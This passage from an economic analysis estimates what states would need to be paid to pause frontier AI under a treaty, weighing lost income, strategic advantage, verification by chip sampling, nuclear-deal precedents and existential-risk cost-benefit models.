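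*AI Can Lift Global Growth* (Estevao, 2026) reports that American investment in information-processing equipment and software rose by 16.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and attributes a large share of American GDP growth to AI-related investment. This is weak evidence about what AI is worth, because GDP counts a data centre when a company builds it, whether or not anyone later finds a profitable use for it. If a treaty stopped the construction, the workers, electricity and money it would have used would also be free for other uses.

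Evidence on the effects of companies using AI is mixed. Karger and colleagues review studies that find productivity gains at individual companies but no clear effect on the economy as a whole. In American data, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to others. A Danish study found a similar fall among young workers, but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI.

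Slow adoption could explain why the overall effect is hard to see. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the price of using some frontier models has fallen by more than 99%, but companies still hesitate because of uncertain regulation, doubts about reliability and the difficulty of reorganising work. Some of those obstacles would also slow the adoption of better models. A company that takes five years to adopt an existing model has little immediate use for a better one, which supports the lower estimates of forgone value.

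None of this rules out a large effect from future AI. The studies measure what past models did, while a state that held back would mostly forgo models that can do things past ones could not. On Sytsma's assumptions, an economy in which AI did a tenth of the research could look almost normal a few years before growth took off.

### What investors expect

Investors have to bet on future models, so their decisions might show what those models are worth. Four big technology companies are together expected to spend $700 billion in 2026. If they want a return of 10% a year and their equipment loses 15% of its value each year, the rate Sytsma assumes for computing hardware, they would need to earn 25% of that amount, or $175 billion, in the first year. If they invested the same amount every year, they would need to earn about $650 billion in the fifth year.

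These amounts equal 0.6% and 2.2% of American GDP, although some of the money would come from customers abroad. They are closer to Acemoglu's estimate and the low end of the OECD economists' range than to Sytsma's. In GATE, the optimal global investment in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion. Epoch AI suggests that the world may be investing far too little, but the model could equally be far too optimistic. In its *Impact report 2025*, Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE still needs calibrating with real-world data.

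Current interest rates also show little sign that investors expect extremely rapid growth soon, according to Barhoumi and colleagues. People who expected to be several times richer in 2045 would have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, which would push up interest rates after inflation. Interest rates are arguably a better test than any AI company's share price, because they reflect expectations about everyone's income.

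A company's market value measures what its shareholders expect to receive. If investors want a 10% return and expect profits to grow by 5% a year, a company that will pay out $50 billion next year is worth $50 billion / (0.10 − 0.05), or $1 trillion. That value would be the same however much its customers gained from its products.

Profits and national benefit can move in opposite directions. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) warns that more intense competition could lower the profits investors expect from AI even if AI makes the economy more productive. Suppose five companies develop equally good models and cut their prices almost to cost. Their shares would fall, but their customers would be better off, and a treaty that prevented the models would cost the country as much as it would have before the price cuts.

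Market values can also overstate the national benefit. Some of an AI company's profit may come from taking customers from other companies, whose shareholders lose what its own shareholders gain. Some of its shareholders live abroad. Much of the value of Google or Microsoft comes from advertising, office software and AI services that a treaty would still allow.

Share prices could give a better estimate once a treaty looked likely. If AI companies lost $2 trillion of market value on the day governments announced a five-year pause, that loss would be investors' estimate of the cost of the pause alone, excluding the value of existing models. Governments would have to subtract any rise in the shares of companies that had feared AI competition, then add what users would lose. The estimate would come too late to set the opening offer, but it could help set the annual payments.

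## The strategic advantage a state would forgo

Strategic value is the hardest part of the minimum payment to estimate because, unlike an AI company's expected profits, it has no market price. It also depends on what rivals have. A country with an extra $100 billion of income can build the same hospitals whatever its neighbours earn, but a better hacking program is worth much less once its rivals have one too. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes how China's military has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. China would gain no advantage from this if its adversaries sped up equally.

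### Stopping together and stopping alone

The next table gives the strategic value of frontier AI to two equally advanced rivals, A and B, in billions of dollars a year. Zero represents the present balance between them. The $150 billion figure comes from the earlier made-up example.

| | B develops | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| A develops | A: 0, B: 0 | A: +150, B: −150 |
| A stops | A: −150, B: +150 | A: 0, B: 0 |

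If the two rivals stop together, neither loses strategic value, because neither gets ahead whether they both stop or both continue. If A stops alone, its strategic value falls from 0 to −150, so it would need to be paid $150 billion a year on top of its lost income. As in the earlier example, A would need the same amount if B were going to stop anyway.

A state that stops alone may lose more than any payment could restore, because it could end up with neither the payments nor frontier AI. Its most likely payer is the rival that continues development, and the further ahead that rival gets, the less it has to fear from breaking its promises. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the United States could offer other countries in AI agreements, warns that very advanced AI might let the leading country abandon almost any commitment with little consequence, for example by making it immune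 to nuclear attack.

Even when both sides stop, the loss cancels out only if each can verify that the other has stopped. If A thinks there is a 10% chance that B will secretly carry on and get ahead, A's expected loss is 10% of $150 billion, or $15 billion a year. Better inspections would lower the price by reducing A's estimate of that chance.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss adding a security processor to AI chips, so that a country could prove to others how it had used them. Two rival blocs could each supply a processor for every chip, which would lock itself if the two disagreed. Testers could also examine a random sample of new chips, perhaps one in 1,000. If B tampered with n chips, the chance that the sample would include at least one of them is:

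1 − 0.999^n

Based on the H100 figures given earlier, a secret training run of 10^25 FLOP, ten times the draft treaty's cap, would occupy about 4,000 chips for four weeks. The sample would have a 98% chance of including at least one of them, but detecting the cheating would also require testers to recognise the tampering. The sampling covers only new chips, so a government worried about cheating should probably be more concerned about chips that its rival bought before the treaty and never declared.

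### Why a freeze suits the leader

A freeze turns a temporary lead into a lasting one. Suppose the current lead is worth $100 billion a year to the leading state and costs the challenger the same amount. The table lists three possible outcomes if both keep developing frontier AI, with made-up probabilities and values in billions of dollars a year.

| If both continue | Probability | Leader | Challenger |
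|---|---|---|---|
| The leader keeps its advantage | 50% | 100 | −100 |
| The challenger draws level | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| The challenger gains an equal advantage | 20% | −100 | 100 |
| Average | – | 30 | −30 |

A freeze would guarantee the leader $100 billion a year instead of an average of $30 billion, a gain of $70 billion. The challenger would lose the same amount, since it would be certain to lose $100 billion a year instead of $30 billion on average. The leader could just afford to compensate the challenger, but then neither would be better off than without the freeze. A deal is therefore worthwhile only if it brings some other benefit, such as less danger or lower spending.

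A deal is harder to reach if both sides are optimistic. If the challenger gave itself a 50% chance of overtaking the leader and only a 20% chance of staying behind, it would expect to gain $30 billion a year by continuing. It would then want $130 billion to accept a freeze, but the leader would still pay at most $70 billion.

Finke estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months. Under a freeze, the United States would keep its better models for as long as the treaty lasted, along with roughly three-quarters of the world's AI compute to run them on. Negotiators could instead set the limit at the level of the best American models and let China catch up, but then the United States would be the one losing an advantage.

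The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. Japan wanted equality, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave.

A challenger that expects to fall further behind should want a freeze. If China thought export controls would double the American advantage, from 100 to 200 in the example, a freeze would save it $100 billion a year, and it might pay for one. American officials think China is in a weak position. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips they can buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own chips. That suggests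 Beijing is more optimistic than Bessent about China catching up.

### What governments already pay for security

The methods below estimate the strategic loss to a state that stops developing frontier AI while its rivals continue. They use the same rounded GDP figures as the income estimates.

Military budgets are the most obvious evidence of how much states value strategic advantage. According to SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military spending, the world spent $2,887 billion on armed forces in 2025, or 2.5% of global GDP. The United States spent $954 billion (3.1% of its GDP) and China an estimated $336 billion (1.7%). Congress has approved more than $1 trillion in US military spending for 2026, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter.

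Changes in military spending are more useful here than totals, because a state that gave up frontier AI would still have its army. Between 2016 and 2025, Germany raised its military spending from 1.1% to 2.3% of GDP, and Poland raised its from 1.9% to 4.5%. If losing frontier AI alarmed a government as much as Russia has alarmed these two, it might value the loss at the size of their increases, 1.2% to 2.6% of GDP. That would be $360 billion to $780 billion a year for the United States and $240 billion to $520 billion for China.

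This method could greatly underestimate what security is worth to a state, because a budget measures only what the state spends on it. Someone who pays $200 for a lock might have been willing to pay $2,000. Ukraine spent about 40% of its GDP on its military in 2025, up from 3.7% in 2016, so a state whose survival is in doubt will evidently pay much more than Germany or Poland. Budgets also change for reasons that have little to do with fear. American military spending fell by 7.5% in 2025, mainly because the government approved no new military aid for Ukraine.

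### The cost of matching the capability

A state could try to make up for not having frontier AI with more soldiers, ships and conventional weapons. If frontier AI would have made its armed forces 20% more effective for the same money, raising its military budget by 20% might restore the balance. This would cost the United States about $190 billion a year and China about $67 billion. The American figure is eight times what the country allocated in 2025 to its Columbia-class and Virginia-class submarines combined.

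The 20% is a guess, and military planners could improve on it with war games in which only one side has the newer systems. It is harder to account for capabilities that have no substitute at any price. For example, thousands of extra analysts couldn't stop a cyberattack that was over in seconds. Rivals would also respond to the larger budget, so a state that tried to buy back its old position might have to keep raising its spending as they raised theirs. SIPRI attributes Japan's current build-up partly to its concerns about China.

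### The chance of a decisive advantage

Some people expect frontier AI to give one country a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that nobody could resist it. A state could price this risk as:

expected loss = increase in the probability that a rival dominates it × loss if that happens

Ukraine's spending gives a rough idea of what a country will pay to avoid domination. If domination is valued on that basis at 40% of GDP, the loss would be $12 trillion a year for the United States and $8 trillion for China. If stopping unilaterally raised the probability of domination by one percentage point, the expected loss would be $120 billion a year for the United States and $80 billion for China. At ten percentage points, it would be $1.2 trillion and $800 billion.

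Both numbers in the multiplication are uncertain. No country has ever had such an advantage from AI, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the probability. Ukraine's 40% is a wartime figure, and foreign aid to its government makes that level easier to sustain. But this is the only one of the four methods that addresses what governments seem to fear most. If the rivals stopped too, the added probability would fall close to the chance that they cheat undetected.

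### What states accepted for giving up nuclear programmes

Nuclear settlements are useful comparisons because they are deals that states actually made. In each of the four cases below, a state gave up nuclear weapons or a nuclear programme while other countries kept theirs.

| Settlement | What the state gave up | What it received or expected | Security promise | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
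| Ukraine, 1994 | About 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads on its territory | Reactor fuel worth about $1 billion, and $700 million in promised American aid | Assurances about its borders, but no promise to defend it | Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022 |
| North Korea, 1994 | Its plutonium programme, which it froze | Two reactors costing about $4.6 billion, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first was ready | A promised American assurance against nuclear attack | The deal collapsed in 2002–2003, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |
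| Libya, 2003 | Its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes | An end to most sanctions, and access to about $1.3 billion in frozen assets | No American promise to defend it | NATO bombed Libya in 2011, and rebels killed its leader, Muammar Gaddafi |
| Iran, 2015 | Most of its enriched uranium and about two-thirds of its centrifuges, under limits of 10 to 15 years | An end to many sanctions, and about $50 billion of its own money that it could actually use | None | The United States left in 2018, Iran exceeded the limits from 2019, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025 |

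Ukraine's settlement comes closest to a sale, but Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine would have had to build its own command system and maintain the warheads without Russian help, so it was selling much less than a working arsenal. It received about $1.7 billion in fuel and aid, if the United States delivered everything it promised. Ukraine spent about 50 times that amount on its military in 2025.

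North Korea never got the reactors it was promised. South Korea and Japan were supposed to pay for most of the construction, and the international consortium in charge spent roughly $1.5 billion before abandoning the project. The United States spent about $400 million, mostly on fuel oil. The plutonium freeze lasted eight years, until the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil shipments stopped.

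Libya and Iran mostly got relief from penalties. Libya probably paid more cash than it received, since it agreed to pay up to $2.7 billion to the families of those killed in the Lockerbie bombing. The $50 billion unfrozen for Iran was already its own money. For both governments, the chance to sell more oil and attract foreign investment was probably worth more than the unfrozen money.

Ukraine's $1.7 billion was about 3% of its GDP at the time, and Iran's $50 billion was about 12%. A one-time payment of 3% to 12% of GDP would be $0.9 trillion to $3.6 trillion for the United States and $0.6 trillion to $2.4 trillion for China. At an interest rate of 3%, this equals $27 billion to $108 billion a year for the United States and $18 billion to $72 billion a year for China.

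This estimate is probably too low for either country. Ukraine's economy was collapsing in 1994, and Libya and Iran were under sanctions. None of them was ahead of its rivals in the technology it gave up. The payers could also threaten them with isolation or attack, but nobody could easily threaten the United States or China in the same way.

The aftermath of past nuclear deals would also raise the price. Ukraine and Libya gave up their programmes completely, and countries they had negotiated with later attacked them. North Korea and Iran kept enough equipment and expertise to resume work when their deals failed. In 2011 North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's disarmament as a trick to make the country easier to invade. A government selling restraint on AI might therefore insist on keeping its data centres and engineers. Under the proposal in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, China could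 at first halt its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement.

The table compares the four methods, in billions of dollars a year, for a state that stops while its rivals continue.

| Method | United States | China | Middle-sized economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in military spending, 1.2% to 2.6% of GDP | 360–780 | 240–520 | 24–52 |
| Military budget 20% larger | 190 | 67 | 8 |
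| Added risk of domination, 1 to 10 percentage points | 120–1,200 | 80–800 | 8–80 |
| Nuclear settlements, 3% to 12% of GDP once | 27–108 | 18–72 | 2–7 |

The second row for the middle-sized economy uses Spain's military budget of $40 billion. The last column is probably too high for this economy, because a country like Spain has no frontier programme that could protect it and relies on its allies. For China, the highest figure is more than 40 times the lowest. The lower estimates put China's lost income at $22 billion to $280 billion a year, and its strategic loss could easily exceed that. But if its rivals also stopped, and China saw a 10% chance that they would cheat successfully, its strategic loss would be a tenth as large, or about $2 billion to $80 billion.

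### Whether such power has a price at all

Many people would say that no sum could compensate a state for becoming much weaker than a rival, because a state needs power to protect everything else it has, including its money. *Sharing the AI Windfall* includes a milder version of this argument. It distinguishes *benefit-sharing*, such as aid that leaves the balance of power alone, from *power-sharing*, which makes the recipient stronger relative to the giver. Benefits alone might not persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, because the United States could later break its word and keep the technology for itself. China might even prefer to attack American data centres before that happened.

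If this view is right, no finite payment would be enough for a state to stop alone, and a fund should not try to raise one. Paying both sides to stop together could still be affordable, because neither would become weaker than the other. But if the loss from falling behind were literally infinite, no payment would be enough for a joint stop either, since even a one-in-a-million chance that the other side cheats would carry an infinite expected loss.

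Governments act as if security has a finite value. Taiwan faces a much larger neighbour that claims its territory, and Donald Trump has urged it to spend 10% of its GDP on defence. It spent 2.1% in 2025 and has pledged to aim for 5% by 2030. Taiwan evidently thinks some extra security isn't worth the cost, but it might still refuse any sum to give up its whole army.

States have also traded strategic programmes before, as the four settlements show. South Africa dismantled six finished nuclear bombs around 1990 without payment, as Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the Soviet threat was fading, which made the bombs less valuable to it. These cases are good evidence that strategic programmes can have a price, and that the price falls when the threat does. They are much weaker evidence that a leading power would sell its lead, because none of these states was ahead of its rivals.

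### What Washington and Beijing say

Trump has bluntly made the case for an unlimited price. After returning from China in November 2026, he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.) But he has also talked about AI in terms of money, saying he was open to "reasonable" regulation, though "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

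Trump's position on limits changed during the autumn. On September 24, before talks with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping at the White House, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The two countries had just held their first AI dialogue (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). After the White House talks, they agreed to hold another exchange on AI's risks and benefits in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, except that Beijing kept the term "AI".

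In a November 10 speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in control. He proposed no limit on the models' capabilities. Six days later the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

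Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes. The written statements from the meeting don't mention the agreement, according to VOA. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A rule about who approves a military operation would leave both countries free to build the most capable systems they can, so they would give up little of the strategic value estimated above.

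Bessent said the race would continue. "We must stay ahead," he said, arguing that American laboratories at the frontier are the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If he is right, stopping alone would also make the United States more vulnerable to attack, and the minimum payment it would accept would have to cover that risk. His argument is much weaker if China stops as well.

Xi's public remarks have been more conciliatory. Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) reports that he said in September that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, and that they should use their strengths instead of guarding against each other. In Shenzhen he called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer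 China-US relations* (2026). Both outlets are Chinese state media, and a challenger that wants access to American chips and does not want to freeze the gap would be expected to say such things. Neither leader has publicly offered to stop developing frontier AI or named a price for doing so.

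## How the danger of AI lowers the price

Fear of a disaster could cancel out much of the income and strategic value that a state would give up. It works on both sides of a deal. The harm that restraint spares the seller comes off its minimum payment, and the harm that it spares everyone else raises the payers' ceiling. In both cases, what counts is how far restraint lowers the probability of disaster:

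harm avoided = fall in the probability of disaster × loss if it happens

A government that thought a disaster was 10% likely whether or not it joined would ask the full price, because joining would not reduce its risk. If it thought joining would lower the probability to 9%, it would lower its price by 1% of what it would lose in the disaster.

### The break-even risk

Governments put a dollar value on deaths by looking at what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes, gives $14.2 million as the current official American figure.

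At $14.2 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $4,800 trillion. The *break-even risk* is how much restraint must reduce the probability of losing everyone to be worth its cost. For the five-year delay that cost $1.4 trillion in the earlier example, it is $1.4 trillion / $4,800 trillion, or about 3 in 10,000.

The next table gives the American minimum payment, in trillions of dollars, for that delay and for the $29 trillion delay in which AI would have raised growth by one percentage point for 20 years. The table leaves out strategic value.

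| Fall in the probability of losing everyone | Harm avoided | Minimum payment if the delay costs $1.4 trillion | Minimum payment if the delay costs $29 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.4 | 29 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 28.5 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 1.4 | 0 | 27.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.8 | 0 | 24.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 48 | 0 | 0 |

The calculation also applies to other countries if the value of a life rises in proportion to income. The lives of a country's people are then worth about 160 times its annual GDP, so any state that would lose 1% of its income for five years has the same break-even risk of 3 in 10,000.

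Suppose a five-year pause by China would cost it 1% of its income, a total of about $900 billion, and lower the chance of a global disaster by 1 in 10,000. That reduction would be worth $320 billion to China, so it would need a payment of about $600 billion. The reduction would be worth about $1.5 trillion to all other countries, including $480 billion to the United States, so they could afford to pay. If the pause lowered the chance by 3 in 10,000, China would need no payment. If it lowered the chance by less than about 1 in 20,000, the pause would cost China more than it was worth to the whole world.

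A fund for China would therefore be useful only if the true figure lay between 1 in 20,000 and 3 in 10,000. That range is narrow compared with how widely people disagree about the danger. The range would be wider for a small country, because its own people would get a smaller share of the benefit.

### Whether lives can be priced this way

Nobody could pay $4,800 trillion, which is about 160 years of American GDP, but the break-even calculation doesn't require it. It requires each American to give up about $4,100 for a reduction of 3 in 10,000, which people could afford. Larger reductions would be harder to pay for. Lowering the chance by 1 in 100 would be worth $142,000 per person, over one and a half times annual GDP per person. A seller can count all of that as harm avoided, but a payer could not hand over anything like it in a year.

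It is also doubtful whether a value based on small individual risks applies to the death of everyone. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, wrote the two best-known papers that attempt this kind of calculation for AI and extinction. He treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he acknowledges that many people feel the two are different, and that this could justify more caution. The $14.2 million also leaves out the later generations that extinction would prevent from existing.

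Governments can also decline to put a dollar value on the lives a policy would save. The United States needed no payment to protect the ozone layer partly because the EPA valued those lives so highly. GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (January 2026) reported that the agency had stopped putting a dollar value on the harm to health from fine particles and ground-level ozone. A government that ignored the value of its citizens' lives in the same way would ask to be paid for all its lost income.

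A delay may also postpone the danger without reducing it. If a five-year pause moves a disaster from 2030 to 2035, everyone gains five years of life. If $14.2 million is the value of 40 remaining years, five years are worth about $1.8 million per person, or $600 trillion for the whole country. The pause is then worth its $1.4 trillion cost if the probability of the disaster is at least 0.23%, about eight times the original break-even risk. Anyone who thinks the danger is 1% or more should therefore still accept the delay without payment.

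### When Jones would stop

In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, each year of using a powerful AI raises consumption by a fraction g, but kills everyone with probability δ. Society should keep using it as long as:

δ × v ≤ g

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 in the United States, because Jones values a year of life at $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year and the risk is 2%, the expected loss of life is worth 2% × 6, or 12% of a year's consumption. This is more than the 10% gain, so society should stop immediately. If the risk is 1%, the loss is worth 6%, so society should continue until people are rich enough for v to reach 10.

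How long that takes depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to people. Economists measure this with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling that even infinite income could not exceed. These are Jones's results for an annual risk of 1%:

| γ | Years of use | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
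|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

The table shows how two governments with identical forecasts could reach very different decisions because they value extra income differently. Jones says he made up the annual risks of 1% and 2%, so a government can't use the table to decide what to do.

In his second model, society gambles once on AI, which either kills everyone at the start or permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. If it doesn't kill everyone, it may also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that society should accept. Its last two columns assume that AI immediately makes everyone infinitely rich.

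| γ | Growth of 10% | Growth of 10%, half the death rate | Infinite income | Infinite income, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 2, a government that expected 10% growth and put the risk above 4.9% would be better off without the AI, so it should accept a permanent halt without payment. If the same government expected AI to double its citizens' lifespans, it would want compensation unless it put the risk above 29%. Expecting infinite wealth instead of 10% growth would raise the threshold only from 4.9% to 7.1%. The highest estimates of forgone income therefore probably overstate what a payment has to replace, since much of that income would go to people who were already several times richer than people are today.

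### How much Jones would spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that development goes ahead and asks how much it would be worth spending to make it safer. He starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and to which Americans responded by reducing their economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP. In today's economy that would be $1.2 trillion, not much less than the $1.4 trillion cost of the delay. Jones notes that nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount, but it is an amount that a country actually gave up.

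His basic rule for the share of income s to spend on safety is:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

*Effectiveness* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests that it is at least 0.01. He assumes a risk of 1% and values a life at 180 years of consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). Multiplying 0.01 by 1% and 180 gives 1.8%.

The full model allows for the fact that effectiveness changes as spending rises. In its main version, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of that risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If X is the total spent, in years of GDP, then:

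remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^X

The best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years, which makes X 1.58 and cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best share is 5.9%. Jones gives no weight to future generations in these figures, but counting one future generation raises the 15.8% to 29.5%.

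Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks from zero to 2%. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP, or $2.4 trillion a year for the United States. In 65% of the simulations it was worth spending at least 1% of GDP, or $300 billion a year, which is what frontier AI was worth in the earlier example. In 33% it was best to spend nothing, usually because the risk was low and the money did little to reduce it.

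Paying another state to hold back is one way to reduce the risk, so these figures suggest that the payers' ceiling is high. But Jones had no data on how effective the spending would be, and his assumed values covered almost the whole range from useless to perfect. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, describes the spending as money diverted from the AI race to safety research, which would let a country keep the AI as well. A treaty payment would have to reduce the risk for less money than that research, and nobody knows whether it would.

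The same caution applies to *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025). It finds that a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to remove the danger, even at the low risk estimates of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher well known for dismissing such fears. But the planner is paying to replace a risky AI with a safe one that makes everybody rich. A state that accepts restraint gives up at least some of those riches, or waits longer for them.

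### The lives that delay would cost

Delay also costs lives if AI would have led to better medicine. About 3 million Americans die each year. If a five-year delay prevented AI from saving just 1% of them, 150,000 more people would die. At $14.2 million each, that is a loss of $2.1 trillion, more than the $1.4 trillion of lost income. The total cost would be $3.5 trillion, and the break-even risk would rise from 3 in 10,000 to about 7 in 10,000. (Many of these people would be old, and counting the years they lost instead of the deaths would make the loss smaller.)

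The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this argument much further. He points out that 170,000 people die every day around the world, which is about 310 million in five years. He compares AI development to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. If superintelligence kept everybody's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live for about 1,400 more years on average, instead of 40. Launching it now, with a probability x of killing everyone, would raise life expectancy if:

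(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom's 97% is far higher than the 29% in Jones's model mostly because they make different assumptions about how much longer people would live and how much they value distant years. When Jones ignores discounting and doubles life expectancy, he gets a limit of 50%, as Bostrom's formula would.

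Bostrom concludes that developers should sometimes wait. He notes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. If safety research reduces the risk over time, the best delay in his model is usually a few years at most, and it is longer when the initial risk is high or people discount the future. It is often best to pause once developers have a system they could deploy, because researchers can learn much more from it than from its predecessors. Such a pause might last months or a few years.

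The compute cap in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would instead stop development well before that point. A late pause should cost states less income because it is shorter, but it might be harder to buy. A state with a nearly finished system would be giving up a strategic advantage it could already see, and its rivals would have good reason to doubt that it was keeping the system switched off.

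Bostrom also lists ways a pause could increase the danger. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. Research might move to military programmes or less cooperative countries. The harm avoided in the formula would then be negative, which would raise the minimum payment. A pause that raised the chance of everyone dying by 1 in 10,000 would cost the United States an extra $480 billion.

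The case for speed is weaker against a limited treaty than against a complete ban. The draft treaty could exempt medical technology, and Bostrom expects AI just short of superintelligence to reduce death rates slowly, because new treatments need clinical trials. His calculation covers only people alive now. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that choosing the best date would also require weighing other considerations. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, calls the accelerationist position abhorrent in present circumstances.

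Economists have only begun to combine the two sides. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), Houlden extended Jones's model to include pauses that make AI safer. He later found an error in his code, and reported in August 2025 that in the corrected version a pause is the best policy in some cases.

### Why governments would ask different prices

A government that considers the danger negligible would ask for compensation for all the income and strategic value it would lose, while a government that fears AI might ask for nothing. A small difference in belief can be enough to change the price this much. In the $1.4 trillion example, one government thinks a pause does nothing for safety, and the other thinks it lowers the chance of everyone dying by 3 in 10,000.

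Experts disagree by far more than that. Jones cites a 2024 survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the average was above 10%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book calls for a global ban, regard disaster as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. Growiec and Prettner place LeCun's estimate near the bottom of the range. If the true risk were 5% and a five-year pause removed a tenth of it, the United States would avoid $24 trillion of harm, 17 times the cost of the cheaper delay.

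These estimates are of limited use for setting a price because they give the total danger, not how much a pause would reduce it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group evidently thinks a long delay would give the world time to prepare. Someone who feared AI just as much but expected other countries to cheat might think the same delay worthless.

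Two governments could even agree about the danger and still ask different prices, because poorer people have more to gain from growth. In Jones's first model, when γ is 2:

v = 7c − 1

Here c is consumption per person as a multiple of the American average, so v is 6 in the United States and 2.5 in a country where people consume half as much. If AI brings 10% growth and a 2% annual risk of extinction, the United States should stop immediately, but the poorer country should continue for more than five years and accept a total risk of about 10%. This difference doesn't appear under the earlier assumption that the value of life rises in proportion to income. China, where people consume much less than Americans do, might therefore want more compensation relative to its income than the United States would.

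Jones points out that AI that could greatly raise living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten humanity. A government that bases its price on $29 trillion of lost income should therefore probably assume a larger danger too. The payers have reason to object if it combines the highest estimate of growth with the lowest estimate of risk.

States being paid to hold back have a reason to hide their fears of AI, since admitting them would lower the price, and payers have a reason to exaggerate the danger. Producing evidence that both sides trust could cost much less than compensation. If joint safety tests convinced the American government that a pause would lower the risk by another 1 in 10,000, the minimum payment it would accept would fall by as much as $480 billion. Finke assumes that any states willing to negotiate limits on AI would already see the danger as comparable to that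 of nuclear war in the 1960s. He expects such states to accept more intrusive inspections, as many did for nuclear materials. If he is right, the states willing to negotiate would also accept less money than the others.

### The unpaid pauses of 2026

Some developers have already accepted short delays without payment. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (*Path to Astra*). OpenAI followed with an open-ended halt in September, and Anthropic with a postponement of at least six weeks in November.

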